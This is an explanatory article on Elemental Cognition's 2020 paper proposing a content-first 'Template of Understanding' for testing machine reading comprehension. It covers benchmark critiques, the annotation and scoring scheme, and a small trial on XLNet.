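# Elemental Cognition's "Template of Understanding": a 2020 proposal for defining and testing machine reading comprehension

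## What the paper says is wrong with reading-comprehension tests

Machine reading comprehension (MRC) is the task of having a computer system read a passage and show that it has understood it, usually by answering questions. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of passages, questions and accepted answers on which anyone can compare a system's score with those of other systems and of people. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that the field was building these benchmarks the wrong way, because designers picked questions for being hard and rarely began by asking what a reader should have understood.

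Jesse Dunietz, Gregory Burnham, Akash Bharadwaj, Owen Rambow, Jennifer Chu-Carroll and David Ferrucci wrote the paper while working at Elemental Cognition. Ferrucci founded the company after leading IBM's work on Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They posted the paper online in May 2020 and presented it on 8 July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing, in the track for papers on that year's theme. It is a position paper with a small experiment. The company also had an interest in the question. Its summary of the paper quotes Ferrucci as saying that a machine able to "read, understand, and explain its answers" is at the core of its scientific mission.

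### How the tests work, and why high scores did not settle much

The best-known benchmark of the period was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles. It has 107,785 questions and uses span extraction, in which the answer to every question is a stretch of text that the system has to find in the passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". The usual score, F1, gives partial credit when the system's span overlaps with the accepted one.

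The main alternative is multiple choice, where the system picks from a short list of candidate answers. Both formats are easy to mark, but both limit what a test can ask. Span extraction rules out questions about anything the passage implies without stating, because there is no span to point to. Multiple choice allows them, but the options give hints. *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) describes span extraction as multiple choice with about 100 options, or far fewer if the system can guess which phrases are likely answers.

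When SQuAD came out, its creators' best system scored 51.0% and people scored 86.8%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems passed the human mark, by then set at 91.22, in September 2018. Systems took ten months to pass the human mark on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that added more than 50,000 questions with no answer in the passage. By 2020 the top scores were 95.38 on the original version and 93.01 on SQuAD 2.0.

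The human score on SQuAD was fairly easy to beat. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that the SQuAD team took one crowd worker's answer as the human prediction and scored it against other workers' answers to the same question. The team had advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. A system that "beat humans" on SQuAD had therefore agreed with hurried crowd workers more often than they agreed with each other. The human score also depended heavily on how it was measured. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset of questions about news stories, gives human F1 on SQuAD as 0.905 by the SQuAD team's method and 0.807 by its own.

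There was also direct evidence that systems were getting right answers for bad reasons. In October 2019 Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* described a test in which a system must pick the unstated premise that connects a reason to a claim. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, scored 77, against 80 for untrained people. Two researchers in Taiwan then noticed that choosing an option containing the word "not" gave the correct answer 61% of the time. After they removed patterns like this from the data, BERT's score fell to 53, no better than guessing. Samuel Bowman, who led the creation of the GLUE collection of language tests, told the magazine that BERT had learned something substantial about language but was "definitely not understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way".

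Few researchers, then, thought that machines could read. The common response was to make the tests harder, a practice that Dunietz and colleagues criticised. *NewsQA* had already suggested in 2016 that more difficult datasets could advance the field now that SQuAD scores were rising. In 2019, the organisers of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, invited other researchers to submit tasks. Bowman and Dahl (2021) recall in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the organisers had to exclude the large majority of submissions because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers.

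### Where the questions come from

Dunietz and colleagues sorted the datasets of the time into four families by the source of their questions, and objected to each.

In the largest family of tests, people write the questions after reading a passage. For SQuAD, one such test, workers earned $9 an hour and spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged them to ask hard questions in their own words and disabled copying from the text. Dunietz and colleagues say that without firmer guidance than this, people tend to write simple questions that a system can answer by matching words. SQuAD's own analysis gives this claim some support, since only 13.6% of the 192 questions its creators examined by hand required combining information from more than one sentence.

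Later datasets in this family added twists, such as HotpotQA's requirement for multi-hop reasoning, in which the reader chains facts from separate places. (Gardner and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of the largest economy in Europe, which requires first working out that the economy is Germany's.) Other designers required arithmetic, included unanswerable questions, or removed any question that an existing model could already answer. Dunietz and colleagues grant that these twists make the tests harder, but object that the designers lost sight of why easy questions were a problem, which was that a system could answer them and still be no use for the jobs people wanted done. The twists lead to different questions, some of which are probably useful, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they are.

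The second family uses questions that people were already asking. In BoolQ and MS MARCO, the questions are search-engine queries, and documents containing the answers are found afterward. Dunietz and colleagues accept that this is a good test for a product that answers common search queries. For anything more demanding, they think it is worse than paying people to write questions, because people don't usually search for what is already obvious to them. And because the passage is found after the question is asked, most of its content goes untested.

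The third family consists of exams written for human students. RACE draws on English-learning materials for Chinese school students, and ARC on standardised science tests. These exams leave out questions that any student who can read the passage could answer. If a story has a woman drop her keys into her bag and walk to the office, no examiner would ask where the keys are when she sits down at her desk. A machine might not be able to answer, and many applications would depend on this kind of understanding. ARC also has the same fault as the search-query datasets, because its passages were an afterthought.

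Programs generate the questions in the fourth family. Dunietz and colleagues criticize this family less harshly, because a designer could in principle give the algorithm everything that matters in a text and have it ask about all of that. The existing algorithms did not do this. WikiHop, for example, follows links through a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities, and produces questions that need several links to answer. The graph holds only a fraction of what the associated documents contain, and nobody chose that fraction on principle. Requiring several links narrows it further. Dunietz and colleagues also object to that requirement, since an application needs certain propositions from a text, and whether each one takes "zero inference steps or seven is immaterial".

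Of the existing datasets, Dunietz and colleagues liked bAbI best. It consists of tiny artificial stories from a simulation in which characters move around, with questions in 20 groups called tasks. Most of the tasks target a form of reasoning, so their usual complaint applies to those. But they considered the tasks about time, positions, sizes, finding a path and characters' motivations closer to their own proposal than anything else available, because the simulation fixes the facts of the story before any question is written. The designer therefore knows what there is to understand and can ask about it. Dunietz and colleagues wanted to work in the same order with real prose. Their reservations about bAbI were that no application had guided the choice of content and that its passages are unrealistically simple.

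### The argument against designing for difficulty

Behind the four sets of complaints is a single argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Reading tests are a means to an end, and the end is useful applications. The paper's examples include a legal tool that compares a claimant's story with legal standards, and a medical one that builds a causal model of a patient's condition.
2. The difficulty of a question is a weak guide to whether an application needs the answer.
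3. People who write questions do not think to ask about what seems obvious to them, even when it is essential to understanding the text.
4. So a designer has to specify the content first, meaning the information that a passage expresses, implies or relies on, and write the questions afterwards.

"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" compares designing reading tests by difficulty to training as a professional sprinter by copying whatever exercises look hard at the gym. The exercises would work some of the right muscles but probably wouldn't make someone a sprinter.

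Premise 3 is needed to answer the objection that the field should just keep adding datasets until together they cover everything. Dunietz and colleagues allow that a truly random walk through the space of possible questions might eventually do this. But human question writers drift towards what they find interesting, and if they all drift the same way, adding more writers will not fill the gaps. The paper cites earlier studies as evidence of this bias, which also fits ordinary experience of what people bother to say.

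Premise 2 has less support. The paper mostly argues for it from the purpose of the tests. The closest it comes to a measurement is its own small trial, in which the language model XLNet scored about 82% on RACE and 37% on questions written from a list of content. That is some evidence that a good score on an existing test does not carry over to other questions, but the trial did not involve any applications, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

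Premise 1 is the easiest for other researchers to reject. Bowman and Dahl describe their goal as primarily scientific. They want machines that understand everyday text comprehensively and reliably, for some specific task and subject area. Someone with that goal has less reason to care which facts a legal-aid tool would need.

### The case for variety, and for difficulty

Gardner and colleagues had set out a different position eight months earlier, at a workshop in November 2019. They postulate that anyone or anything able to correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it, though they call this a sufficient condition and say there may be other ways to show understanding. A test should therefore ask as many kinds of question as possible. They list kinds that existing datasets had neglected, such as how sentences fit together into a whole, what background knowledge the text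 relies on, and whether the writer meant to persuade. In one of their examples, a text says that Bill loves Mary and that Mary has just learned she has cancer. Anyone who has understood it knows that Bill will be sad. Gardner (2019) also wrote, in his slides for the same workshop (*How will we know when machines can read?*), that current benchmarks could not convince "a reasonable researcher" that machines can read, and that no single group could build a sufficient test alone.

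Gardner and colleagues agree with Dunietz and colleagues that SQuAD tests only a small part of reading comprehension, that designers should choose deliberately what to cover, and that tests should probe the picture of the world a reader forms from a text. They disagree about what to cover. Gardner and colleagues list phenomena of language and reasoning, and hope that progress on a few dozen of them would substantially improve reading in general. Dunietz and colleagues list facts about the passage, which for short stories means where things are, what happens when, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do.

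If someone can say in advance what readers will need from a text, a list of content has the practical advantage that a designer can tell when the test is complete. Otherwise, variety is safer because it spreads the risk. "Arbitrary questions" never run out, and Gardner and colleagues admit that it is not clear beforehand what their scope should be.

In another paper, *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue that a fixed question with a gap for a name, such as "When was [name] born?", hardly tests whether a system understands questions. The system can learn the template as if it were a number, and rewording it several ways does not help, because the system can memorise all the versions. This warning applies in principle to the question templates that Dunietz and colleagues proposed in 2020. It may matter less for their test, because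 they wanted to test understanding of the story, and a system that has memorised the form of "where is the dog now?" still has to find out where the dog is.

Bowman and Dahl defend difficulty itself because it is hard to show which of two systems is better when both answer nearly every question correctly. If current systems score around 80%, a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement of one percentage point. Going from 98% to 98.1% is the same 5% cut in errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 questions with ten annotators each would cost over a million dollars, on optimistic assumptions. They therefore demand that benchmarks become "much harder and/or much larger". A content-first test would have the same problem if systems came to answer nearly all of its questions, however well its designers had chosen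 the content.

That has since become common among benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks could no longer be used to reliably distinguish the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to stay challenging for years now do so only for months.

However, Bowman and Dahl share Dunietz and colleagues' objection to choosing questions because machines fail them. They say that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Filtering out whatever one model can already do may remove skills that the task requires, and a new model can then score highest by making different mistakes from the old one instead of fewer. This makes the two papers easier to reconcile, since a test designer can choose what to ask about based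 on the content and still consider difficulty when deciding how many questions to ask.

Bowman and Dahl mainly doubt that the 2020 proposal's approach can be applied widely. They say that experts who write a test favour the phenomena that experts already study. Dunietz and colleagues avoided this by borrowing their list from outside language technology. Bowman and Dahl call this a direction worth pursuing, but they are not sure that suitable lists exist for most tasks, or that the lists would be thorough enough to turn into datasets. The 2020 paper only partly answers this doubt, because it offers a list for one kind of text, which Dunietz and colleagues chose partly because psychologists had already studied what people take away from it.

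An attendee saved part of a related discussion at the conference in a reply to a forum post, Joe's *ACL 2020 highlights* (2020). Sowmya Vajjala, a computational linguist, had pointed the authors to an article from language teaching on how to write comprehension questions. The article gives teachers a scheme that sorts questions by the comprehension skill they require: literal understanding, reorganisation (combining pieces of information from different parts of a text), inference, prediction and so on.

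Dunietz replied that the types would mostly be useful for error analysis. For example, you would decide in advance that the system should work out from a certain text that Maria died at the age of 55, then count its success or failure under "reorganisation". He was less sure that the types should help to generate questions, since the paper argued that questions should follow from the information applications need. He called this an initial reaction, and it is consistent with the paper. But it relies heavily on the list of content, because error analysis won't reveal that the system got Maria's age wrong if the designer didn't think to list it.

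## Deciding what a reader of a story should understand

To list a passage's content before writing any questions, a designer needs some idea of what the passages will be about. Dunietz and colleagues therefore proposed writing a Template of Understanding (ToU) for one class of texts at a time, and wrote one for short stories. The template is a set of general questions, which the designer fills in with the particular people, things and events of each passage. The answers are the minimum a reader should understand.

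### Why stories, and why invented ones

Many documents that people want computers to read are stories in a broad sense, because they relate a series of connected events. The paper mentions patient histories, customer complaints, intelligence dispatches and financial news. Stories also require more of a reader than explanatory prose does. Psychological research suggests that people draw more inferences from stories, and storytellers leave much everyday knowledge unstated.

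Dunietz and colleagues recommended fiction for the test because a system can't look up the answers. It might give the date of a famous battle correctly without having read the passage, but it can find out where an invented dog is only by reading the story. Dunietz called original stories "un-Googleable" in *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). This advantage lasts only while a story is new to the system, since published stories can end up in a language model's training data.

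Choosing stories also let Dunietz and colleagues borrow a list of content from psychology without committing themselves to any one application.

### What the template takes from psychology

Since the early 1980s, many psychologists have held that readers build a "situation model", a mental representation of the situation a text describes rather than its words. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, illustrate this with a 1972 experiment. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later they often thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake, although the change in wording was the same. The two versions describe the same scene when the turtles are on the log but not when they are beside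 it, so people had apparently remembered the scene.

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser (1995), in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*, proposed that readers connect the events of a story along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality (what the characters are trying to do). Dunietz and colleagues credit this work with four elements, and the template, which Ferrucci proposed, has four parts, none of them for the protagonist. Dunietz and colleagues say they have no separate category for who did what to whom, and that much of this information will appear in the descriptions of events.

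That probably works for keeping track of who is involved, but it leaves no obvious place for what the characters are like. In a post about mental models, Elemental Cognition discusses a kindergarten story in which Mia is about to win a race but turns back to help her friend Enzo after he falls, and concludes that Mia seems to be kind. None of the template's questions is directly about traits like this.

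The psychological evidence is also stronger for some parts of the template than for others. In their 1998 review, Zwaan and Radvansky found a great deal of evidence that readers routinely keep track of causes. They found no strong evidence that readers spontaneously keep track of space, although readers can do so when asked. Time had received the least study. Dunietz and colleagues say that people reading stories attend primarily to all of these, a stronger claim about space than the review supports. The better argument for the spatial questions is that an application may need information about where things are, whether or not a casual reader would notice it.

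The paper also draws on *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* for causes and motives. In this 1977 book on how computers could understand stories, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson argued that understanding language means linking sentences by cause and effect, according to the summary on CogSci Summaries. Writers often leave the causes out, so connected text is usually harder to understand than single sentences.

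### The four questions

The template for stories has these parts:

- Spatial: "Where are entities positioned over time, relative to landmarks and each other?" The answers should also cover how things are physically oriented and where events happen.
- Temporal: "What events and sub-events occur, and in what order?" The answers should also give the stretch of the timeline during which each state of an entity lasts.
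- Causal: "How do events and states lead mechanistically to the events and states" that the text describes or implies?
- Motivational: "How do agents' beliefs, desires, and emotions lead to their actions?"

The word "mechanistically" separates the last two questions, so the causal one covers a plant turning brown and the motivational one covers a person deciding to move the plant. Ideally, a system could answer all four questions about every entity and event that the story mentions or implies, though some of these matter more than others.

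Dunietz and colleagues leave out the story's message, its similarity to other stories and most questions about counting. They point out that a system can often work out a count from the other answers. For example, if it knows when a patient started and stopped taking a drug, it can count how many times she tried it. Leaving out the message is more serious, because a reader could say where Aesop's fox stood, when it jumped and why it gave up on the grapes, and still miss the moral.

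This is why Dunietz and colleagues call the template a plausible lower bound on what a machine ought to comprehend. Answering its questions is necessary for understanding the story but may not be sufficient. Gardner and colleagues' standard of answering arbitrary questions is much more demanding.

### The hunter with the broken wrist

An appendix to the paper applies the template to a story that a legal tool might have to read. A landowner's property borders public land where people may hunt. A hunter follows a buck onto the property and steps on the remains of an old stone wall, which crumble, and he breaks his wrist. He later says he didn't see the boundary sign, and he threatens to sue for much more unless he is paid $10,000. The tool would help the landowner decide whether the threat has enough merit to justify hiring a lawyer.

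| Kind | Question | Answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where did the hunter break his wrist? | On the landowner's property | Owners may be liable for injuries on their land, though perhaps not to trespassers |
| Temporal | Has he sued? | No, but he may | If he had, the owner might need a lawyer even against a weak case |
| Causal | Why did his wrist break, when it could have stayed intact? | He stepped on the wall and fell, because it was in disrepair | The wall's condition makes the owner's responsibility more plausible |
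| Motivational | Why did he say he hadn't seen the sign, when he could have kept quiet about it? | He wants people to believe he entered by accident, which may or may not be true | The law may treat accidental entry differently, and he may be lying |

The system would try to answer these questions while reading, even if no user asked them. Some of them expose gaps in the account. For instance, the story leaves out when the wall fell into disrepair, so the tool might flag this for a follow-up question.

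Answering one question also leads to another. The hunter may have crossed the boundary because he didn't see the sign. But this explains the crossing only if he would have stopped had he seen it, so the answer assumes that he prefers to stay within the law. Dunietz and colleagues note that someone could challenge this assumption. A system that stopped at "he didn't see the sign" would miss it.

Dunietz and colleagues use the example to make a reasonable case that a legal tool would need this content. But they wrote the story themselves, drawing on several news reports, and also chose the questions. They do not report trying the template with lawyers or a working tool.

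### Writing a record for Rover

Using the template in a test requires a set of correct answers for each story. A trained annotator writes these in plain English, following guidelines on how to apply the template's questions and how much detail to give. Dunietz and colleagues call the resulting document a Record of Understanding (RoU).

Their example is a fragment about a dog called Rover. It is raining. When Allie arrives, Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back inside.

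The annotator begins with place, putting Rover in the yard from when he runs out until he runs back in, and in the house from then until the end. The fragment mentions neither a yard nor a house, so even these entries rely on inference. The entries for time include Allie arriving just before Rover runs out, Rover barking just before he runs in, and rain still falling at the end.

Questions about why something happened are harder, because people accept many kinds of answers. Dunietz and colleagues narrow the range of answers by treating every why-question as a comparison. "Why did Rover come inside?" becomes "Why did Rover come inside, rather than remaining where he was?" They took this approach from philosophical work on causation and social science research on the explanations people look for. They admit it may seem unintuitive, since people rarely state the alternative when they ask why,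 but say listeners usually infer a sensible one.

The right answer depends on the alternative chosen. If John is walking carefully, his reason for going somewhere explains why he isn't standing still, while something like ice on the path explains why he isn't walking normally. Comparing alternatives also helps explain choices between competing wishes. Mia wants to win her race, so a full explanation of why she turned back must include that she wanted to help Enzo more than she wanted to win, not just that she wanted to help him.

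A later study gives some evidence that people can write explanations in this form. For *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021), researchers asked annotators why one answer to a common-sense problem was more likely than another, and turned the explanations into templates such as "Q are _ while P are _". Annotators given these templates found a suitable one for over 82% of 100 further problems. However, these problems came with two answers to compare, whereas someone annotating a story has to think of the alternative themselves.

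Once the annotator has chosen an alternative, the answer is a causal chain, a series of linked statements running from a root cause to the outcome. Each link describes both the real world of the story, where the root cause held and led to what happened, and an alternative world, where the root cause was different and led to something else. Dunietz compared this to the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a nearby possible world, in which everything is the same except for one small change. He added that the annotators sometimes consider several such worlds, and don't care whether they are metaphysically real.

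The annotator then explains each link, usually by giving a general rule about the world and a supporting fact that makes the rule apply to this story. Rover's chain looks like this:

| Link in the chain | General rule | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|
| If he runs in, he will be inside; if he stays put, he will be outside | Running to a place gets you there | Rover is outside |
| Inside, he won't get rained on; outside, he will | Rain tends to fall on things outdoors and not on things indoors | It is raining |
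| He would rather not get rained on | Most dogs would rather not | None given |

The last row should presumably include the fact that Rover is a dog. Dunietz included it when he explained the scheme at the conference, but it is missing from the published record, which is only partial.

Experimental evidence supports including the general rules. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a study in which some people read that Mark poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and the bonfire went out. Others read that he placed the bucket by the bonfire and it went out. The first group was quicker to answer the question "Does water extinguish fire?" The researchers' explanation was that the first group had already used this rule to connect the two sentences. *GLUCOSE* (2020), a dataset of explanations for children's stories, also pairs each specific statement with a general rule.

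### Causes that end in events, and motives that end in preferences

Rover's chain is motivational, because he chose to go inside. The paper's example of a mechanistic chain explains why a plant turned brown. The plant has little light rather than lots, so it is unhealthy rather than healthy, and so it looks brown rather than green. Everything in this chain has already happened, and it ends with the event in the story, the plant turning brown.

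Rover's chain mostly concerns the future. The first two links are what he expects to happen if he runs inside, and the last is his preference for not getting rained on. Dunietz also calls this preference the root cause, because it leads Rover to act. Since the other links are expectations, they can explain his action even if they are wrong. If the roof had leaked, he would still have run in to get out of the rain.

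An explanation can also combine the two kinds. In *Braid*, a paper on Elemental Cognition's reasoning software, Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci (2020) consider a story in which Zoey buys a mint plant and puts it near a sunny window. Explaining why she puts it there requires two facts about plants, that one near a sunny window gets light and that plants need light to be healthy, and one fact about Zoey, that she wants the plant to stay alive.

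Reut Tsarfaty, a computational linguist, questioned this account of motives in the chat at the ACL conference. She thought the paper reduced motivation to "what if", which she considered a very small part of it. People also act on goals (a company wants to meet its financial targets), on tastes (someone prefers to sit outside) and on morals (you should not drink and drive). The reply to Joe's forum post that preserved Dunietz's remarks about reading skills also includes this exchange.

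Dunietz replied that she had found a point the paper "glossed over", and that the scheme did allow for all of these. A motivational explanation always starts from a preference about what will follow from an action or happen alongside it, but the preference can be of any kind. Joanna would prefer her organisation to meet its targets. Timmy would rather sit outside than inside. Alice would prefer not to violate her moral standards by driving drunk. The annotator then explains each preference with a rule about what people find desirable or undesirable.

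In principle, the annotator should also state the rule that connects a preference to an action, which is roughly that people often do what they believe will bring about the outcome they prefer. Repeating this in every explanation would be unwieldy, so annotators could take three general rules for granted:

- Agents act to realise their preferences.
- Agents act to fulfil their obligations.
- Agents act to conform to their moral standards.

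This partly answers Tsarfaty. The scheme can include her examples, but Dunietz's wording for Alice does not mention a preference, and he would not need three rules if preferences covered everything. He also expected there to be other kinds of motive that the team had not yet found.

The appendix says that the hunter "likely prefers staying within the law to violating it". That would be true whether he respects the law or fears a fine, and the difference could matter to an application. To tell these motives apart, the annotator would also have to explain the preference.

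### Trying it with five annotators

Dunietz and colleagues tested the procedure in a small pilot. They developed guidelines with five annotators, trying the guidelines out on 12 stories and revising them along the way. They reported their observations but published no agreement statistic, so readers can't check how similar the annotators' records were.

Annotators agreed more about space when they first sketched each scene and then turned the sketch into statements. The sketches seemed to help them notice facts the story only implied, and some annotators said sketching made the work easier. This fits Zwaan and Radvansky's conclusion that readers can track space when asked but may not do so otherwise.

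For time, annotators generally agreed on what happened and in what order, but differed mainly on which unstated events to include. Dunietz and colleagues were considering having annotators draw timelines.

Annotating causes and motives went better than expected. Annotators made similar causal claims and ended their explanations with general rules of similar detail. They were less consistent in how they divided a causal chain into links and nested explanations under those links. They occasionally chose different alternatives for comparison, and sometimes left out rules or facts that seemed self-evident.

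Those omissions are awkward for the proposal because Dunietz and colleagues had criticised question writers for overlooking the obvious, and here annotators sometimes did the same despite having guidelines. The guidelines were still a draft, and Dunietz and colleagues thought more examples and training would help. The annotators had also helped develop the guidelines, so it is hard to say how well newcomers would agree.

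### Where an explanation should stop

Any explanation in a record could continue further. One annotator might stop at the rule that most dogs don't like being out in the rain. Another might add that Rover doesn't like rain because he doesn't like getting wet, and that dogs often don't. A third could ask why dogs don't like getting wet. Dunietz and colleagues let an explanation end at general knowledge, but this example contains general knowledge at more than one level. Explanations can also end at the three rules that annotators may assume, a stopping point chosen for convenience.

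Studies of human readers don't settle what a reader should understand either. Zwaan and Radvansky describe experiments in which people remembered pairs of events best when the causal connection between them was moderately strong. The researchers proposed that readers work out a connecting step when they need one, and that they don't need one when the connection is obvious. If so, a list of the steps people work out while reading would omit many of the obvious ones, which are the ones Dunietz and colleagues most wanted to test.

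An application could settle how deep the explanations should go. The hunter's legal position may depend on why he would have stopped at the boundary, so that is worth explaining. Nobody has a comparable reason to ask why Rover dislikes getting wet. But Dunietz and colleagues chose stories partly so that they would not have to specify an application, which leaves the depth to each annotator's judgement. They dealt with this by combining several annotators' records and giving more weight to content that more of them included.

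## Turning that understanding into a test, and the trial on XLNet

### From several records to one weighted rubric

Dunietz and colleagues took their way of combining records from research on automatic summarisation, where two good summaries of the same articles can differ. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the pyramid method to deal with this in their 2004 paper, *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. Several people summarise the same documents, and an annotator looks for pieces of content that recur, whatever the wording. Each piece is weighted by the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, all four summaries mention that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, which gives that piece a weight of 4. The date of the indictment, 1991, appears in only three and has a weight of 3. The method is called a pyramid because few pieces have the highest weight and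 many have the lowest.

To score a new summary, the grader adds up the weights of its pieces and divides by the highest total possible with that number of pieces. Suppose two pieces have a weight of 4 and four have a weight of 3. The highest total for a summary with four pieces is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one piece of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that nobody else mentioned totals 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10, so its score is 10/14, or about 0.71.

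For stories, someone would merge the annotators' Records of Understanding in the same way into one rubric of weighted "nuggets". If all five annotators wrote that it was raining and only one wrote that Rover dislikes getting wet, the nugget about the rain would count five times as much.

The method suits stories less well than summaries. People leave details out of a 100-word summary because those details matter less, but the annotators in the pilot sometimes left out rules because they seemed self-evident. A rubric weighted by mentions would give those rules little weight. Nenkova and Passonneau also acknowledge that their scores ignore how pieces of content depend on each other. That matters more for a causal chain, since a system could mention the rain, the house and Rover's preference without connecting them.

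Nenkova and Passonneau call building a pyramid "laborious" and found that using four or five summaries gave the best balance between effort and reliability. When graders compared a summary with only one other, its score could change by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the other. Dunietz and colleagues do not say how many records a story would need.

### Ways to score a system

Even with a rubric, someone has to decide whether a system's answers match it. The easiest option is to ask broad questions, such as what happened and in what order, and have a program compare the system's answers with the annotators'. The standard programs, such as ROUGE and BLEU, mainly count shared words, so they would give similar scores to "the old man tricked Mr. Green" and "Mr. Green tricked the old man". When Nenkova and Passonneau ranked summaries by word overlap and by pyramid score, the average correlation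 between the rankings was never above 0.35, and they would have needed 0.85 to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

Human graders can instead check the system's answers against each nugget. They can recognise a correct answer in unexpected words, but they are expensive and don't always agree on which answers are good enough. They may also credit the system with more than it wrote when its answer is short.

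Targeted follow-up questions reduce that last risk. The grader asks about one nugget at a time, and a suspicious grader can ask for the same fact in several ways to check that the system answers correctly each time. This is probably the most convincing test, at least when graders know the shortcuts systems tend to take. But it requires even more of the graders' time, and two graders may question the same system differently.

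Dunietz and colleagues also suggest doing without the rubric. Judges would see two systems' answers to the same question and choose the better one, perhaps rating accuracy, depth and coherence separately. Comparing answers makes omissions easier to notice, and nobody has to write the correct answer in advance. However, this assumes that judges will prefer answers that resemble their own understanding of the story, and the separate ratings would need pilot studies. The comparison also shows only which system did better, and both may have understood very little.

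Most of the work in a multiple-choice test comes at the start, when people write a question and several wrong answers (distractors) for each nugget. Marking then takes almost no effort. But choosing an answer is easier than producing one, and systems sometimes do well on such tests without seeing the passage. Dunietz and colleagues therefore did not consider multiple choice adequate in the long run. They used it for their trial because existing systems could take a test in that form.

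### How they built the trial

Elemental Cognition tested XLNet, a 2019 model, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on questions from the RACE dataset. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected 97,687 four-option questions about 27,933 passages for *RACE*. XLNet's reported accuracy on the dataset was 81.75%, compared with 73.3% for crowd workers. The ceiling was 94.5%, the share of sampled questions that were unambiguous and had a correct answer.

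The trial used the first two narrative stories in RACE's development set, a portion that researchers keep apart from the training data. One annotator drafted a record for each story and wrote a question for every statement in it. Several people then helped to write the distractors, using one or more of these approaches:

- making a small change to the correct answer that alters its meaning
- reusing language from the passage, especially words that appear near the question's own words
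- using words that commonly go with the words in the question

For example, one question is about why the old man in one story made his first offer to a driver, Mr. Green. The correct answer is that he was appearing to help Mr. Green while actually tricking him. The three distractors swap the two men, swap helping and tricking, or do both. All four options contain nearly the same words, so matching words doesn't help identify the correct one.

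The test had 201 questions in 98 variant groups. Each group had two or occasionally more questions meant to get the same information, and XLNet got credit for the group only if it answered all of them correctly. Spatial or temporal questions made up 29% of the test, and causal or motivational questions made up 71%. Each question had at least four answer options, with an average of 5.1.

Two colleagues with non-technical degrees also took the test. They got 96% and 91% of the variant groups right, so the questions were at least answerable.

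### Mr. Green and the Sun Hotel

In this story, Mr. Green is driving in the evening and asks an old man at the roadside whether he knows the Sun Hotel. The man offers to show him the way and gets into the car. After about twelve miles they reach the man's own small house, where he asks Mr. Green to stop. He then tells Mr. Green to go back nine miles, where he will see the hotel on the left.

RACE has five questions about this story. Here each is beside one of the new questions about a related part of it:

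| Question in RACE | Answer | New question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Mr. Green want to sleep? | In a hotel | Why was he seeking help in the first place? | People like to sleep comfortably at night |
| Why did he stop his car? | He saw an old man | What did he hope the man could do? | Tell him where the hotel was |
| Where did the man promise to take him? | To the Sun Hotel | Where did the man expect them to drive? | To the house |
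| Why didn't the man stop him at the hotel? | He wanted to get home | Why did the man's plan work? | Mr. Green wouldn't know where they were really going |
| How far was the hotel from where they met? | About three miles | On which side did they pass the hotel? | On the right |

The second row shows the difference best. Seeing an old man explains why a driver would stop only if you also know that the driver is lost and that local people often know the way. The new questions ask about these steps separately. Others ask who was in the car at each stage, or whether the car window was probably up or down when Mr. Green asked for directions. The story never mentions a window, but anyone picturing the scene knows that it was probably down.

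Some RACE questions do require more than superficial reading. The one about distance requires subtracting nine miles from twelve, and the one about passing the hotel requires recognizing the trick. Lai and colleagues had crowd workers label 500 RACE questions, and 59.2% of the labels were for some kind of reasoning. But a question that requires reasoning may still require little of the passage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *DCMN+* that 87% of a sample of 50 needed only one or two sentences.

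The hotel is nine miles back from the man's house, and the men had driven about twelve miles from where they met to reach the house, so they must have passed the hotel. It will be on Mr. Green's left on the way back, so the car passed it on his right on the way out, when he was travelling along the same road in the opposite direction.

This is a fair question about what the story implies, but many people who enjoyed the story would have to stop and think about it. It is therefore hard to call the answer part of the minimum that any reader should understand. The question about who was in the car is a better example of what Dunietz and colleagues wanted.

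### The results

| | All | Spatial and temporal | Causal and motivational |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Per question** | | | |
| XLNet | 37% | 33% | 38% |
| Chance | 15% | 20% | 13% |
| Humans | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| **Per variant group** | | | |
| XLNet | 20% | 14% | 23% |
| Chance | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Humans | 93% | 90% | 95% |

One way to read these scores is to ask how far XLNet got from guessing towards human performance. Per question, it closed (37 − 15)/(96 − 15), or 27%, of the gap. Per variant group it closed (20 − 4)/(93 − 4), or 18%. (The chance figure of 4% looks slightly off, since it is lower than the figure for either type of question, but using 5% would change the result by only about one point.)

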